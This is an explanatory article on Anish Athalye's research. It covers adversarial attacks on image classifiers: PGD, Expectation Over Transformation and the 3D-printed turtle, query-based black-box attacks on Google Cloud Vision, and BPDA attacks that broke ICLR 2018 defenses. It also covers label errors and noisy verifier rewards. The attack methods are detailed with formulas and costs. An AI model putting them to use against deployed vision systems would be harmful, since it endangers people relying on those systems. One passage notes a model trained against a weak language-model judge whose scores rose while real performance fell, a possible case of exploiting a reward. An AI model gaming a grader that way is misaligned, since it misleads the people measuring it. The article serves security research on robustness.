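# Anish Athalye on false robustness claims in machine learning

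## Adversarial examples and Athalye's career

Anish Athalye is a computer scientist who works on machine learning and computer security. He became known in 2017 and 2018 for his attacks on image classifiers and his criticism of how other researchers tested their defenses against such attacks. He and his co-authors argued that many of these defenses looked robust only because their designers had tested them with attacks that could not work on them.

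The attacks produce adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Athalye's best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier classified as a rifle. The claim about testing comes mainly from a 2018 paper on "obfuscated gradients" that he wrote with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. As a graduate student, he told Scientific American that some neural networks outperform humans, but "it seems that we can trick them pretty easily", according to MIT News.

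### How an attacker uses the gradient

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and outputs a probability for each possible label. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, or 3,072 in all. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters θ, to lower a loss L(θ, x, y). The loss is high when the model gives the correct label y a low probability on the input x.

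Training uses the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and calculate how the loss changes with each pixel value. The result, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel value, and the entry's sign indicates whether raising or lowering that value slightly would increase the model's error. The attacker therefore doesn't have to search blindly through the possible small changes.

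Changes too small to notice can matter this much because their effects add up across thousands of pixel values. For a small change δ to an input x, the loss is roughly L(x) + ∇ₓL · δ. If no pixel value may move by more than ε, the attacker raises the loss most by moving every value the full distance ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. If ε = 0.031 and, for simplicity, all 3,072 gradient entries have the same size g, this change adds about 95g to the loss. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the loss by less than 2g.

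The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, is the largest change the attacker may make. Here it applies to each pixel value separately (the ℓ∞ measure). Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ε of 0.031 is about 8 steps on the original scale (0.031 × 255 ≈ 7.9), so a value of 120 can become anything from about 112 to 128.

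### Projected gradient descent

The straight-line estimate above holds only close to the starting image. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack in this field, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start from the original image x, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
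4. If a value has strayed more than ε from the original, bring it back to the edge of the budget, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

In symbols, with Π for the return to the budget in step 4:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

With α at 2 steps on the 256-level scale, a pixel value of 120 with a positive gradient goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128 and then stops, unless the sign changes later and sends it back. (The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

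PGD needs a gradient that shows how to change the image to fool the model. If a defender rounds every pixel value to one of a few coarse levels before classification, most tiny changes to a pixel don't alter its rounded value. The gradient through the rounding step is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD never leaves its starting point and the tester records a high robustness score. Images that fool the model may still lie within the budget, and an attacker who finds another way to choose directions can reach them. Researchers call it gradient masking when a model doesn't give an attacker useful gradients but adversarial examples still exist.

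### Threat models and robust accuracy

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, but can still estimate a gradient by comparing the outputs for many slightly different inputs. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. To run a targeted attack with PGD, the attacker replaces y with the chosen label and reverses the sign of the step, so that the loss for that label falls.

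Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. If PGD makes a model misclassify 400 of 1,000 test images, its robust accuracy on them is at most 60%. It could be far lower, since a better attack may succeed on some of the other 600. A measured value is therefore always an upper bound, and how close it is to the true value depends on the attack. Ordinary accuracy doesn't have this problem because measuring it doesn't require finding the worst input. Andrew Ilyas, who worked with Athalye on the early attacks, told MIT News that the research is about "optimizing for the worst case" instead of the average one. Because measured robustness depends on the attack, Athalye and others came to insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against the particular defense.

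### Adversarial training

One family of defenses makes no attempt to hide the gradient. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples that an attack makes against it during training. Aleksander Madry's group at MIT gave the method its usual form in 2017, as a problem with a minimum on the outside and a maximum on the inside:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

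In the inner part, the attacker finds the change δ within the budget that maximizes the loss for each image x with label y. E is the average over the data. In the outer part, the defender looks for parameters that keep this average worst-case loss low.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice defenders use PGD to approximate a solution. Each training step then needs several extra gradient computations, which makes the method slow. The measured robust accuracy of an adversarially trained model is still an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. But the model has been trained against strong attacks and an attacker can use its gradients, so a failed PGD attack on it is better evidence of robustness than a failed attack on the rounding defense above.

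### From MIT to Handshake

Most of Athalye's formal training was outside machine learning. The Org's *Anish Athalye*, a third-party career profile, dates his bachelor's degree at MIT to 2013–2017 and lists internships at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Google, Dropbox and, in 2017, OpenAI. For his master's degree, he built a framework for proving properties of distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers (Athalye, 2017, *CoqIOA*). He built it in Coq, proof-assistant software that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

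His doctoral work continued in that direction. His MIT CSAIL profile page, *Anish Athalye*, last updated in June 2023, still lists him as a PhD student in PDOS, its group for parallel and distributed operating systems, but he has since finished. His dissertation under Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich, *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024), deals with hardware security modules, small devices that guard cryptographic keys. Such a device can leak secrets through the time it takes to answer. Athalye's framework, Parfait, lets a developer prove that a device leaks no more than a short specification allows. For one certificate-signing device, the proof covers 2,300 lines of code and 13,500 lines of hardware description, and the specification is 40 lines long.

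A proof of this kind covers every attack that fits its model of the device, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, whereas robust accuracy measures performance only against the attacks someone has tried.

The work on adversarial examples began as a side project. LabSix, which did the work, describes itself as an independent, entirely student-run group of MIT undergraduates and graduate students. According to MIT News, the students had no faculty co-authors to vouch for them and published their study under the name "Lab 6", a play on Course 6, MIT's label for its electrical engineering and computer science department.

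In 2021, while a doctoral student, Athalye founded the company Cleanlab with Curtis Northcutt and Jonas Mueller, two other MIT computer scientists. It sold software that finds and fixes errors in datasets, and Menlo Ventures, one of its investors, lists Athalye as chief technology officer. In *Letter from the CEO*, Northcutt (2026) announced on 28 January 2026 that Handshake had acquired Cleanlab. Handshake began as a hiring platform for college graduates and now also supplies human-labeled data to AI companies. TechCrunch's *AI data labeler Handshake buys Cleanlab, an acquisition target of multiple others* described the deal as mainly a way to hire people, with nine Cleanlab employees, including the three founders, joining Handshake's research organization. A paper from April 2026 lists Athalye's affiliation as Handshake AI.

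### Wrong labels and noisy rewards

Athalye's later work includes other cases in which people relied on a measurement or guarantee that was worth rechecking. For example, on 20 December 2021 he published a blog post, "Inverting PhotoDNA", about recovering pictures from the short digital fingerprints that Microsoft's PhotoDNA system uses to recognize known images of child abuse.

The larger case concerns test labels. A model's accuracy on a benchmark is the share of its answers that match the test set's labels, which researchers mostly take as correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked the labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they began with an algorithm called confident learning. It uses a model's predictions on examples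 outside its training data to estimate how often each true class carries each wrong label, and from that the number of errors. They then flagged that many examples, choosing those where the model's probability for the given label was lowest relative to its probability for the best alternative.

Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, reviewed each example the algorithm flagged, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a random sample. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, so counting every flag as an error would have roughly doubled the estimate.

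The error rates ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches, and averaged at least 3.3%. In the validation set of ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs, the authors confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or about 6%. That figure is a lower bound, because experts also found problems with 16% of a random sample of ImageNet images that the algorithm had not flagged. The authors put the true figure nearer 20%.

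Correcting the label errors did not change which model came first on the full test sets. The ranking of 34 ImageNet models stayed largely the same, a milder result than the paper's title suggests. The order reversed only on the mislabeled images for which the workers agreed on a different label. On those images, NASNet-large fell from first by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models learn the labelers' systematic mistakes. They also calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if such images made up around 9% of the ImageNet test data, up from 2.9%.

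The reversal calls for some caution because the predictions that flagged the ImageNet candidates and supplied the alternative labels came from a ResNet-50. A corrected label on this subset is therefore one that a ResNet had already scored highly, which may have helped models of the same family. This would not explain everything, since the authors saw a similar pattern among 13 models on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images. But the flags there also came from a relative of the models they highlight, a VGG network.

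Developers now often improve language models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several answers to a problem, an automatic verifier scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Verifiers make mistakes. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured how much these mistakes harm training by adding them on purpose. They trained Qwen3 8B, a fairly small open model, on short Python problems with three unit tests each. For each group of answers, they inverted every test result with probability p.

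Up to p = 0.20, the trained model's score stayed within 1 percentage point of the 0.890 it reached without noise. At 0.30 it lost about 2 points, and from 0.40 it dropped substantially. This is plausible because training uses each answer's advantage A, its score relative to the rest of its group, and inverting the whole group turns A into −A. If that happens with probability p, the expected advantage is (1 − 2p)A, which keeps the right sign and 60% of its original size at p = 0.20 and reaches zero at p = 0.50. However, the data are too limited to fully support the paper's title. There were only 90 validation problems, and the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The paper does not give a general threshold.

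Another group's results support that restraint. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), the researchers replaced a fraction of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, performance held up when 30% of the answers were wrong. Beyond that, the outcome depended on the model and the subject. In mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% wrong answers, while Llama models got worse starting at 50%.

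Random inversions are also a mild kind of error, because they do not consistently favor any particular bad answer. Plesner and colleagues also tested a more realistic kind, in which a second language model, the judge, predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the judge's scores kept rising. They trained only once with each judge, and they do not claim to know what, if anything, the model had learned to exploit.

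## The 3D-printed turtle and the attack on Google Cloud Vision

PGD assumes that the attacker sets every pixel value the model receives. Someone who alters a physical object has less control, because the camera's distance and angle and the lighting all change the picture. Two groups found that such changes removed most of an adversarial example's effect.

In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) ran ImageNet classifiers on one region of an altered image. Accuracy returned almost to its level on unaltered images. They suggested that training teaches a network to tolerate changes in an object's size and position, but that the perturbation stops working when it is shifted or rescaled. They tested digital crops rather than photographs from new viewpoints.

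In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed stop signs altered to fool YOLO, a system that finds and labels the objects in a scene, and photographed the printouts. When they used an attack much like PGD, YOLO detected the altered signs 45% as often as unaltered ones from 0.5 meters and 96% as often from 1.5 meters. They also drove a car with a windshield camera toward altered signs, and YOLO rarely got them wrong. They argued that a car could take a majority vote over successive frames, and that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could build ones that worked under most viewing conditions.

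The evidence was weaker than the claim in the title. At 1.5 meters YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs, so the comparison at that distance rests on few detections, and the authors acknowledged that they had done only a simple test of angle. The larger problem is that they had optimized each altered sign for one fixed picture. Their results are good evidence that such attacks fail from a moving car, but not that an attack designed to account for the movement would fail.

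### Expectation Over Transformation

Athalye's answer first appeared in the same month, July 2017. LabSix's later post, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), illustrated the problem with a picture of a tabby cat that a classifier mistook for guacamole. When the picture was rotated slightly, the classifier recognized the cat again.

The remedy was to include the rotation in the optimization. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called their method Expectation Over Transformation (EOT). The attacker first chooses a distribution of transformations t, such as rotations, changes of brightness and added noise. An ordinary targeted attack raises the log-probability of the chosen label y* for a single altered image x′. EOT raises its average over the transformations, minus a penalty for visible change:

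max over x′ of Eₜ [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

The logarithm heavily penalizes any view in which the attack fails badly. Suppose one image gives the chosen label a probability of 0.9 in nine views and 0.01 in a tenth, while another gives it 0.6 in all ten. The second has the higher average log probability (−0.51 against −0.56), so the optimization favors images that work moderately well in every view over images that work very well in most views but fail badly in one.

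The second term compares the altered and original images after the transformation, as the classifier would receive them. LAB codes colors so that numerical distance roughly matches how different two colors look to people. The weight λ sets how heavily visible changes are penalized. It replaces the fixed budget ε, so no single pixel has a hard limit. In Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine*, Athalye explained why subtlety matters. People would investigate a road sign that looked "all psychedelic", he said, but a sign that looks normal to them and not to a self-driving car is "a much scarier scenario".

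For a solid object, x is the texture, the color pattern that covers its surface, and t draws the object with that texture in some pose. The attacker can't average over every possible pose, so each gradient step uses a sample:

1. Choose a batch of 40 poses at random. New poses are expensive to compute, so the authors reused up to 80% of the previous batch and added at least 8 new ones.
2. Render the textured object in each pose, and apply random changes of lighting, color and noise.
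3. Compute the gradient of the objective for each rendered picture and carry it back to the texture.
4. Average these gradients over the batch, change the texture accordingly, and keep its values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

Step 3 requires a gradient through the renderer, the program that draws the object. For a fixed pose, each screen pixel is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so Athalye and colleagues wrote the picture as Mx + b, where x is the texture. If a screen pixel shows a point midway between two texture pixels, its row in the matrix M has 0.5 in those two places and zeros elsewhere. A background pixel's row is all zeros, and its color comes from b. They modified a renderer to output which part of the texture lands on each screen pixel, and used that to build M and b for every new pose. Multiplying the gradient with respect to the picture by the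 transpose of M gives the gradient with respect to the texture.

For the physical prints, they also modeled how cameras and printers change colors. They multiplied brightness by 0.5 to 2 and shifted it by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Color accuracy varied between prints, so they scaled each color channel separately by 0.7 to 1.3 and shifted it by up to 0.15. They also added random noise to imitate the camera's. They allowed any rotation of the object, but varied the camera distance only from 2.5 to 3.0, a ratio of 1.2, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled theirs. The method therefore addressed the objection about angle and light much more fully than the one about distance.

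### The turtle, the baseball and the wording

All the tests used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier from Google whose parameters were public, and the researchers picked the target labels at random. They began with 1,000 two-dimensional images and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of the views and the correct label in 0.9%. Without the perturbation, it gave the correct label in 70.0% of the views.

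The attack's average success rate fell to 83.4% on simulated solid objects, measured over 100 random poses for ten 3D models with 20 target labels each. The results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points, and the attack did poorly on some objects.

Athalye and his coauthors then used a commercial color 3D printer to make a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. They took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82% of its photographs, another wrong object in 16% and a turtle in 2%. It labeled the baseball an espresso in 59%, another wrong object in 31% and a baseball in 10%. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. The classifier correctly identified unaltered prints of both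 objects in every photograph.

The caption of the paper's first figure describes the turtle as classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint". The caption refers to a video in which the label holds consistently, but the turtle was not classified as a rifle in 18 of the 100 photographs. LabSix repeated the phrase in its post and wrote that the baseball "classifies as an espresso at every angle", although it was not classified that way in 41 photographs. Athalye's own group had claimed more than it had measured, which he would soon criticize defenders for doing.

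Despite the overstatement, the reassurance doesn't hold. A majority vote over the photographs, which Lu and colleagues had proposed as a safeguard for cars, would label the turtle "rifle" and the baseball "espresso."

Other limits matter more. The attack covered one classifier whose gradients the authors could compute. They chose the viewpoints by hand, walking around the objects and moving them up and down, and they declined to call the photographs a random sample. Some of the perturbations are plainly visible, although people can still recognize the object. A wider range of transformations generally requires a larger visible change, and EOT guarantees nothing outside the range the attacker chose. (Within it, the same averaging also works against defenses that randomly transform their input, as Athalye showed with several of the ICLR 2018 defenses.)

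A classifier also has an easier task than a detector like YOLO, which must find the object in a scene before labeling it. In October 2017, Lu's group still maintained in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the reassurance held for detectors. By December, about five months after first giving that reassurance, the group had built its own counterexamples, which it presented in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) as the first of their kind.

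LabSix's *Press* page lists more than twenty articles about the turtle, several with "Google's AI" in the headline, although the students had attacked a freely available model and not a Google service. Vanian (2017), in *Why Google's Artificial Intelligence Confused a Turtle for a Rifle*, reported that Google declined to comment on the project but pointed to two of its own papers on such attacks. Athalye told Vanian that tools from Microsoft and the University of Oxford had been fooled too, a result that is not in the paper. In MIT CSAIL's announcement, *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, he said that "something is broken with how neural networks work". The team cautioned there that it had no evidence of anyone using such objects, and that disguising a bomb would be extremely difficult, partly because airport security uses X-rays.

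### Attacks without the gradient

Companies that sell image recognition rarely give outsiders the model's parameters. The students acknowledged this in LabSix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), calling the white-box assumption "rarely applicable" to deployed systems. In their second paper, they estimate the gradient from the model's answers instead of computing it directly.

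The obvious way to estimate a gradient is to nudge one pixel value at a time and watch the output. For a color image of 299 by 299 pixels, the size Inception v3 takes, this costs 536,406 queries for a single gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, nudged all the values at once in random directions, using an existing method called natural evolution strategies (NES):

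∇F(x) ≈ (1 / σn) · Σᵢ δᵢ F(x + σδᵢ)

F is the probability of the target label, each δᵢ is a pattern of random noise the same size as the image, σ is a small step (0.001 in the tests) and n is the number of queries (50). The attack used every pattern together with its negative. Suppose the target's probability is 0.0103 after adding a pattern and 0.0101 after subtracting it. The slope in that direction is 0.0002 / 0.002 = 0.1, so the pattern gets a weight of 0.1 in the average. A pattern that lowers the probability gets a negative weight.

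With only 25 pairs of patterns for 268,203 pixel values, each estimate is very rough. But the estimates are in the right direction on average, and much of their error cancels over the hundreds of PGD steps the attack takes.

Athalye and his coauthors tested targeted attacks on Inception v3 in three settings, all with ε = 0.05. In the query-limited setting, the attacker sees every label's probability, but each query takes time or money. They cite one commercial service that charges $2.40 per thousand queries, so an attack with a million queries would cost $2,400.

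In the partial-information setting, the service returns only its top few labels with their scores. To get a picture of skiers classified as a dog, the attack starts from a photograph of a dog, because "dog" isn't on the list for the skiers and so has no visible score to raise. It then moves the dog photograph toward the skiers picture in small stages, limiting each pixel to an ever-narrower range around its value in the skiers picture. Between stages it uses NES to raise the score for "dog", and it narrows the range only as far as "dog" stays on the list.

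With label-only access, the attacker also can't see the scores. The attacker instead adds slight random noise to the image many times and counts how often the classifier still returns the target label. An image well inside the region classified as the target keeps that label more often than one near the boundary, so NES can use the count as a score. With 50 noisy copies for each of the 50 points, one gradient estimate takes 2,500 queries instead of 50.

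| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The first two rows cover 1,000 images each and the last only 100. At the price above, the median attack would cost about $28 in the first setting and about $6,500 in the last. These success rates were measured without a tight limit on queries, since even the "query-limited" attack could use up to a million per image. Hiding the scores made the attack much more expensive but did not prevent it.

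None of these images had to survive a change of viewpoint. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), the first version of the paper, combined NES with EOT to make ten images that had to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. The classifier gave the target label to 95.7% of the rotated views, but each image took 3.78 million queries on average, even with ε doubled to 0.1. These were flat images rotated by software. The group did not make a turtle with the black-box method, so its two papers together don't demonstrate a physical attack on a model the attacker can't inspect.

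### Google Cloud Vision

Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels customers' pictures, was a harder target than Inception v3 because Google published no full list of its labels, the number of labels varied from picture to picture, and the scores were not probabilities. Ilyas and colleagues used the partial-information attack on a photograph of skiers, which the service had labeled "skiing", among other things. The altered version still looked like the skiers, but the service's top labels for it were "dog" at 91% and "dog like mammal" at 87%. It still applied the label "snow", at 84%.

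The paper describes this as the first targeted attack on the service, and its abstract claims to break it. Its evidence is that one picture, with a perturbation limit of ε = 0.1, or about 25 steps on the 256-level scale. It doesn't report a success rate or the number of queries for Google's system. Morris (2017) reported a second case in Fortune, in which the service labeled a picture of four machine guns as probably a helicopter. These examples show that the attack could work on a commercial system, but not how often it would.

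Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, later attacked Google Cloud Vision with about 500 queries, compared with about 20,000 in earlier work. A query limit that would have stopped the 2017 method might therefore not have stopped theirs.

### Physical attacks in 2026

Physical patterns can still mislead machine vision. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack on stereo cameras, which estimate distance by matching the views from two lenses. Repeated stripes or checks can cause a wrong match because they look alike. When Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger braking. The researchers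 found the same weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models.

This attack needs only a simple pattern and changes an estimated distance rather than a label, so it doesn't show whether an EOT texture would fool a current classifier. The same error can also occur without an attacker, for example at a striped fence. Rampazzi's team modified the depth software to recognize repeated patterns and the AI models to respond differently to them. They tested these defenses in simulations and on a real vehicle.

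## The ICLR 2018 defenses

The classifier that labeled the turtle a rifle had no defense. By early 2018, researchers had proposed many defenses, and some seemed to withstand PGD and similar attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested the defenses accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference.

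Athalye and his coauthors counted 13 defense papers at ICLR 2018 in their talk on *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Nine claimed robustness against white-box attacks without offering a mathematical guarantee. Seven of these relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six completely and one partly.

The first version of the paper, from February 2018, claimed more. Its abstract referred to "all defenses accepted to ICLR 2018", although the text excluded three. It reported that seven of eight defenses relied on obfuscated gradients and that all seven had been circumvented. One of the seven was Defense-GAN, and Athalye and his coauthors later found that their attack on it did not work.

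Obfuscated gradients are gradient masking that results from a defense's design. The paper distinguishes three causes:

- Shattered gradients come from operations such as rounding, which have no useful derivative, or from numerical errors that make the derivative wrong.
- Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defense, which gives the same image a different gradient each time.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation. The gradient picks up a factor at every step, and fifty factors of 0.8 multiply to about 0.00001, while fifty factors of 1.2 multiply to about 9,100.

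### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

Many defenses clean up an image before an ordinary classifier receives it. If g is the cleaning step and f the classifier, the defended model computes f(g(x)). When g involves rounding or JPEG compression, the gradient through it is zero or undefined. But g must also leave the picture recognizable, so its output is close to its input. The attacker can therefore treat g as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues called this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). For an image x̂:

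∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂  ≈  ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker runs the altered image through the defense, computes the classifier's gradient at the defense's output, and uses that gradient to adjust the altered image. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors average out enough for the attack to succeed.

Some defenses convert the image into a different format, so g(x) is no longer close to x. The attacker then picks a smooth function h that behaves roughly like g, and uses g in the forward pass and h in the backward pass. When the researchers used h in both passes, the attack failed completely against one defense and became many times less effective against another.

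### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues, in *Thermometer Encoding*, proposed a defense of this second sort. It builds on the theory that adversarial examples exist because networks respond almost linearly to their input. To break the linearity, the defense replaces each pixel value x with a row of l zeros and ones:

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 but not 0.7, so its code is 1111110000. Any value between 0.6 and 0.7 gives the same code, so PGD gets no useful gradient, just as when a defender rounds the pixel values.

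However, the encoding doesn't remove the adversarial examples. With ε = 0.031, a pixel of 0.66 can't reach either neighboring threshold, but a pixel of 0.62 can fall to 0.589 and lose its sixth 1. Since the thresholds are 0.1 apart, roughly 60% of pixel values are close enough to a threshold to cross it.

For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues used this stand-in:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

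For 0.66, τ̂ gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. The paper states that rounding these values down ("floor") recovers the thermometer code, but that would give ten zeros. Rounding them up gives the correct code, 1111110000. The error looks like a misprint and doesn't affect the attack, which uses the real encoding in the forward pass and only the slope of τ̂ in the backward pass.

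The slope is 1 for the first six entries and 0 for the last four, so the estimated gradient for the pixel is the sum of the loss gradients for the entries that are on:

∂L/∂x ≈ Σ ∂L/∂τₖ, over all k with k/l < x

Suppose a pixel of 0.62, which has the same code, has loss gradients of −0.3, 0.1, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.3 for its first six entries. They add up to −0.7, so PGD lowers the pixel. Once it drops below 0.6, the sixth entry switches from 1 to 0 and the loss rises by about 0.3. The estimate was good enough for the attack, though it is crude. It counts all six entries when only the sixth can change, and it ignores the seventh, which a brighter pixel might switch on.

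Because ordinary PGD can't handle the codes, Buckman's group designed an attack that could, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA), to test the defense. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, the encoded model kept 50% accuracy against LS-PGA, and 80% when it was also trained on LS-PGA examples. BPDA lowered the 50% to 0% and the 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. The paper's explanation is that the model had trained against a comparatively weak attack and so had not learned to resist a stronger one.

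### Random defenses

For stochastic gradients, the remedy was EOT, the averaging method behind the turtle, applied here to the defense's own randomness.

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomly switches off some of a network's internal units, mostly those with weak signals, and scales up the rest. Its designers had tested it only with a single-step attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step and reduced accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. They also had to limit the size of the gradients, because SAP divided by numbers very close to zero.

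Another defense enlarged each 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a frame 331 pixels wide. That allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. The strongest attack its designers tried used a small fixed set of combinations and left accuracy at 32.8%. They called an attack over many more combinations "computationally impossible". But EOT samples only some of the combinations at each step, and it reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

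### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Both defenses with vanishing or exploding gradients use a generative model, which learns what normal images look like, to "purify" the input. PixelDefend searches near the input for a more probable image. Its designers reported 46% accuracy at ε = 0.031 and considered an attack through the whole process impractical because the gradients vanish and took too much computation. BPDA avoids both problems by treating the purification as if it did nothing when computing gradients, and it reduced accuracy to 9% on 500 images. Combining PixelDefend with an adversarially trained classifier made the classifier no more robust.

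*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) was harder to attack. Its generator G turns a short list of numbers z into an image. The defense uses gradient descent from several random starting points to search for the z whose image is closest to the input, then classifies G(z) instead of the input. Samangouei et al. argued that the gradient descent loop would make white-box attacks difficult.

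The proposed remedy was reparameterization. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that the defense leaves its output unchanged: g(h(z)) = h(z). The loop then drops out of the calculation, and the attacker can compute the gradient of f(h(z)) with respect to z. For Defense-GAN the natural choice of h is the generator itself, so Athalye and colleagues searched for an image G(z) that was close to the original but misclassified:

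min over z of ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

Here ℓ is low when the classifier is wrong, and c weighs that against closeness to the original. The search always succeeded, with changes averaging 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. (These are ℓ₂ distances, which measure the size of the change across the whole image, divided by the number of pixels.)

This proves that the generator can produce adversarial examples. The attack breaks Defense-GAN only if g(G(z)) = G(z), which doesn't hold because the defense's search is imperfect. The search often turns such an image into a slightly different one that the classifier gets right. The first version of the paper nonetheless listed Defense-GAN's accuracy as 0%. An appendix to the final version states that the attack "does not" succeed on the actual defense and reports a BPDA attack instead, which left 55% accuracy. Reparameterization,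 the paper's proposed remedy for this type, therefore broke none of the nine defenses as their designers had built them.

The 55% is only an upper bound, and it comes from MNIST, the easiest dataset in the study. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) later reported that BPDA reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 26.61% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

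### All nine results

The table gives the figures from the final version. Budgets are ℓ∞ unless marked otherwise, and accuracies are for each defense without added adversarial training.

| Defense | Gradient problem | Data | Budget ε | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 5% |
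| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ₂) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ₂) | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Madry's group) | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 47% |
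| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 15% |

The paper isn't fully consistent about two of these rows. Its text gives a budget of 0.05 for the input transformations and an accuracy of 16% for cascade adversarial training. Rows with different datasets aren't comparable, so Defense-GAN's 55% on handwritten digits doesn't make it a better defense than adversarial training, which has 47% on color photographs.

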